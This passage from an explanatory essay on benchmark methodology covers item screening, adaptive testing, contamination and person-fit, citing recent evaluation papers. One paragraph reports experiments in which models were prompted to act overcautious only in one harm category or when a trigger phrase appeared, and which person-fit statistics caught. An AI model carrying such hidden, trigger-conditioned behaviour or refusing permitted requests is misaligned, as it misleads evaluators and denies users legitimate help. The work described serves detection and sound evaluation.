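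Luo and colleagues compared their ranking of the models with ten external benchmarks, including doctors' preferences and safety tests, which provide a more independent check. Deleting 41% of the items changed the rank correlation with one of these benchmarks by 0.004 and left the other nine the same to three decimal places. Deletion therefore brought almost no measurable gain outside the test, but it also did little damage to the ranking of existing models. These results don't show how deletion would affect a model with a new design.

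Suppose a test has 70 text items and 30 chart items, and that among the reference models, success on the chart items is unrelated to success on the text items. A new system solves 60% of the text items and 90% of the chart items, 69 in total. An older system solves 80% and 30%, 65 in total. A screen like the medical one would probably delete the chart items because they do not correlate with the main factor. The older system would then lead by 80% to 60%.

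If the 30 chart items had wrong answer keys, deleting them would be right. The loadings can look the same whether or not the keys are wrong, so someone has to read the items. *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how makers of human tests combine statistics from a trial run with a review of the content, then revise or replace faulty items. For AI benchmarks, the paper recommends looking more closely at items that fail to separate strong models from weak ones, since the wording may be ambiguous or the key wrong.

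Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) make a good case for screening items in this way in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. If a test measures one ability, success on any item should correlate positively with success on the others, so they flag items with negative correlations and have experts review them. On nine benchmarks, the experts found clear flaws in up to 84% of the flagged items. Even in the best case, about one flagged item in six had no clear flaw, and automatic deletion would have discarded it.

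Correcting items can also help a new kind of system. Truong, Tu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before other researchers revised the faulty questions, and second from the top afterwards. About 5% of the questions were invalid, which is enough to change the order of leading models when their scores are close.

The choice of threshold matters for new designs. Truong, Tu and colleagues show that sound items can correlate negatively when a test measures several abilities. This can happen when a trait that helps on one item hurts on another, as caution does on the safety tests described earlier. An item that depends on an unrelated skill would have a correlation near zero. A rule that flags negative correlations might or might not flag it, but the medical study's threshold of 0.30 would exclude it.

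### Choosing the next items

Some evaluators shorten tests by choosing each item according to the system's earlier answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this with safety benchmarks. After each answer, they re-estimated the model's ability θ and picked the item with the most information at that ability:

I = a²P(1 − P)

Here a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's estimated chance of success. Information is highest when P is one half, so the method avoids items that look far too easy or too hard for the model. About ten items chosen this way estimated scores on several benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that this does not show that the same items will remain informative for future models.

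A difficulty scale that does not suit a system can lead this procedure to a misleading estimate. The earlier system has an ability of −2 in diagrams and +2 in algebra. Suppose all items below 0 on the scale are diagrams and all items above 0 are algebra. The test begins near 0. If the first item is algebra, the system has an 88% chance of solving it. Its estimated ability then rises, the test offers more algebra, and the estimate settles near +2. If the first item is a diagram, the system has a 12% chance of solving it, and the estimate will probably settle near −2.

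Two runs could thus place the same system four units apart. Neither would show misfit, because all response patterns are equally probable when every item has an estimated 50% chance of success. The evaluator could prevent this discrepancy by requiring a fixed number of items from each topic.

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) provides some evidence on how well shortened tests work for unfamiliar systems, though it concerns choosing whole benchmarks, not single items. It picked five benchmarks from a larger collection and used them to predict models' results on the rest. Predictions were usually worse for a model family left out of the selection. On MTEB, a collection of tests for models that turn text into numerical representations, the selected benchmarks explained 87% of the variation for one left-out family and only 32% for another.

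Leaving out a family hardly changed which MTEB benchmarks the method selected, so the larger errors came mainly from differences between the new models and the old ones. But a new developer does not always cause larger errors. Bowyer and colleagues found that leaving out one family at a time barely affected their predictions.

### The cost of not screening

Giving up screening would not protect new systems either. If older systems have seen the test items and a new one has not, the new one ranks too low. A buyer may also rely on a skill that the contaminated system lacks, such as probability in Alder's case.

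Sühr and colleagues discuss the danger of trusting misleading scores. They argue that reports of AI systems passing the bar exam encourage misplaced trust, and mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by AI. They don't show that the lawyers had relied on exam results, so the case better illustrates the consequences of misplaced trust than its cause.

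Person fit can also expose behaviour that a total score hides. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extremely cautious only about one category of harm, or only when a certain phrase appeared. This shifted the estimated abilities by just 0.24 to 0.35 units. At a cutoff that flagged 10% of genuine models, l_z flagged 90% of the runs with the category instruction and 97% of those with the trigger phrase. These models were only following a prompt, so models trained to hide such behaviour might be harder to catch.

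### Flag, recalibrate or report a profile

An evaluator can keep most of the benefit of screening by testing flagged models further instead of excluding them. Suppose that a follow-up with fresh items catches 90% of the contaminated models it examines and wrongly condemns 5% of the clean ones. In the invented population, the policies would have these results:

| Policy | Contaminated models still trusted | Clean models rejected |
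|---|---|---|
| No screening | 200 | 0 |
| Exclude every flagged model | 80 | 703 |
| Test every flagged model further | 92 | 35 |

Further testing lets through 12 more contaminated models than exclusion does, but rejects 668 fewer clean ones. This result assumes that the follow-up test is fair to unusual systems. If its new items were harder for them than the old ones, it would again penalise clean systems for being unusual. The evaluator would also have to retest 823 models, and should pay for some or all of this, because a small developer with an unusual system might otherwise withdraw.

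Recalibrating with similar systems addresses the cause of much innocent misfit, but it needs enough of them. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on the safety benchmark HarmBench. It did not estimate separate item properties for each developer, because nobody had established that this works with such small groups. A truly new kind of system may have no similar systems. If there are some, they may share its contamination, and recalibrating with them would make the effects of that contamination look normal.

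Reporting a profile of narrower scores beside the total requires no such group. The HarmBench study divided the items into direct requests for harmful help, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. Estimating a separate ability for each type predicted held-out answers better than any version with a single ability. The study also found a handful of items on which OpenAI and Anthropic models of equal overall ability behaved differently. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers matched models on the narrower scores. Some may still reflect real differences between developers, but matching on the total alone had made the items look more uneven than they were.

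Two models with almost the same total score can answer very different sets of items correctly. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning items. A version of Phi-3-mini solved 3,253 items and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B solved 3,239, but on 2,158 items exactly one of the two was right.

Their method places models and items on a map and subtracts the distance between them from the usual Rasch terms:

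ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b − distance

A system is more likely to solve items near it on the map than equally difficult items farther away. A system with unusual strengths can therefore have its own position on the map, whereas a single-ability model would only show that the system fits poorly.

But doing well on a group of items doesn't always reflect a skill. On a logic task with yes-or-no answers, a model called BgGPT solved all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No", the same result it would get by always answering "Yes". Luo, Jiang and colleagues therefore estimated how much each model gained or lost depending on which answer was correct. When they removed this effect from the scores, the Phi model fell from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th.

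Adjusting a ranking does not necessarily make it fairer. In a separate experiment, 17 models chose between labelled options, and the researchers scored them on the labels. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with one based on the full text of the options, but adjusting for label preferences lowered the correlation to 0.88. Luo, Jiang and colleagues do not treat the text-based ranking as the true one, and say the right choice depends on what the evaluation is for. An evaluator who adjusts scores for a suspected distortion should therefore publish the unadjusted totals too.
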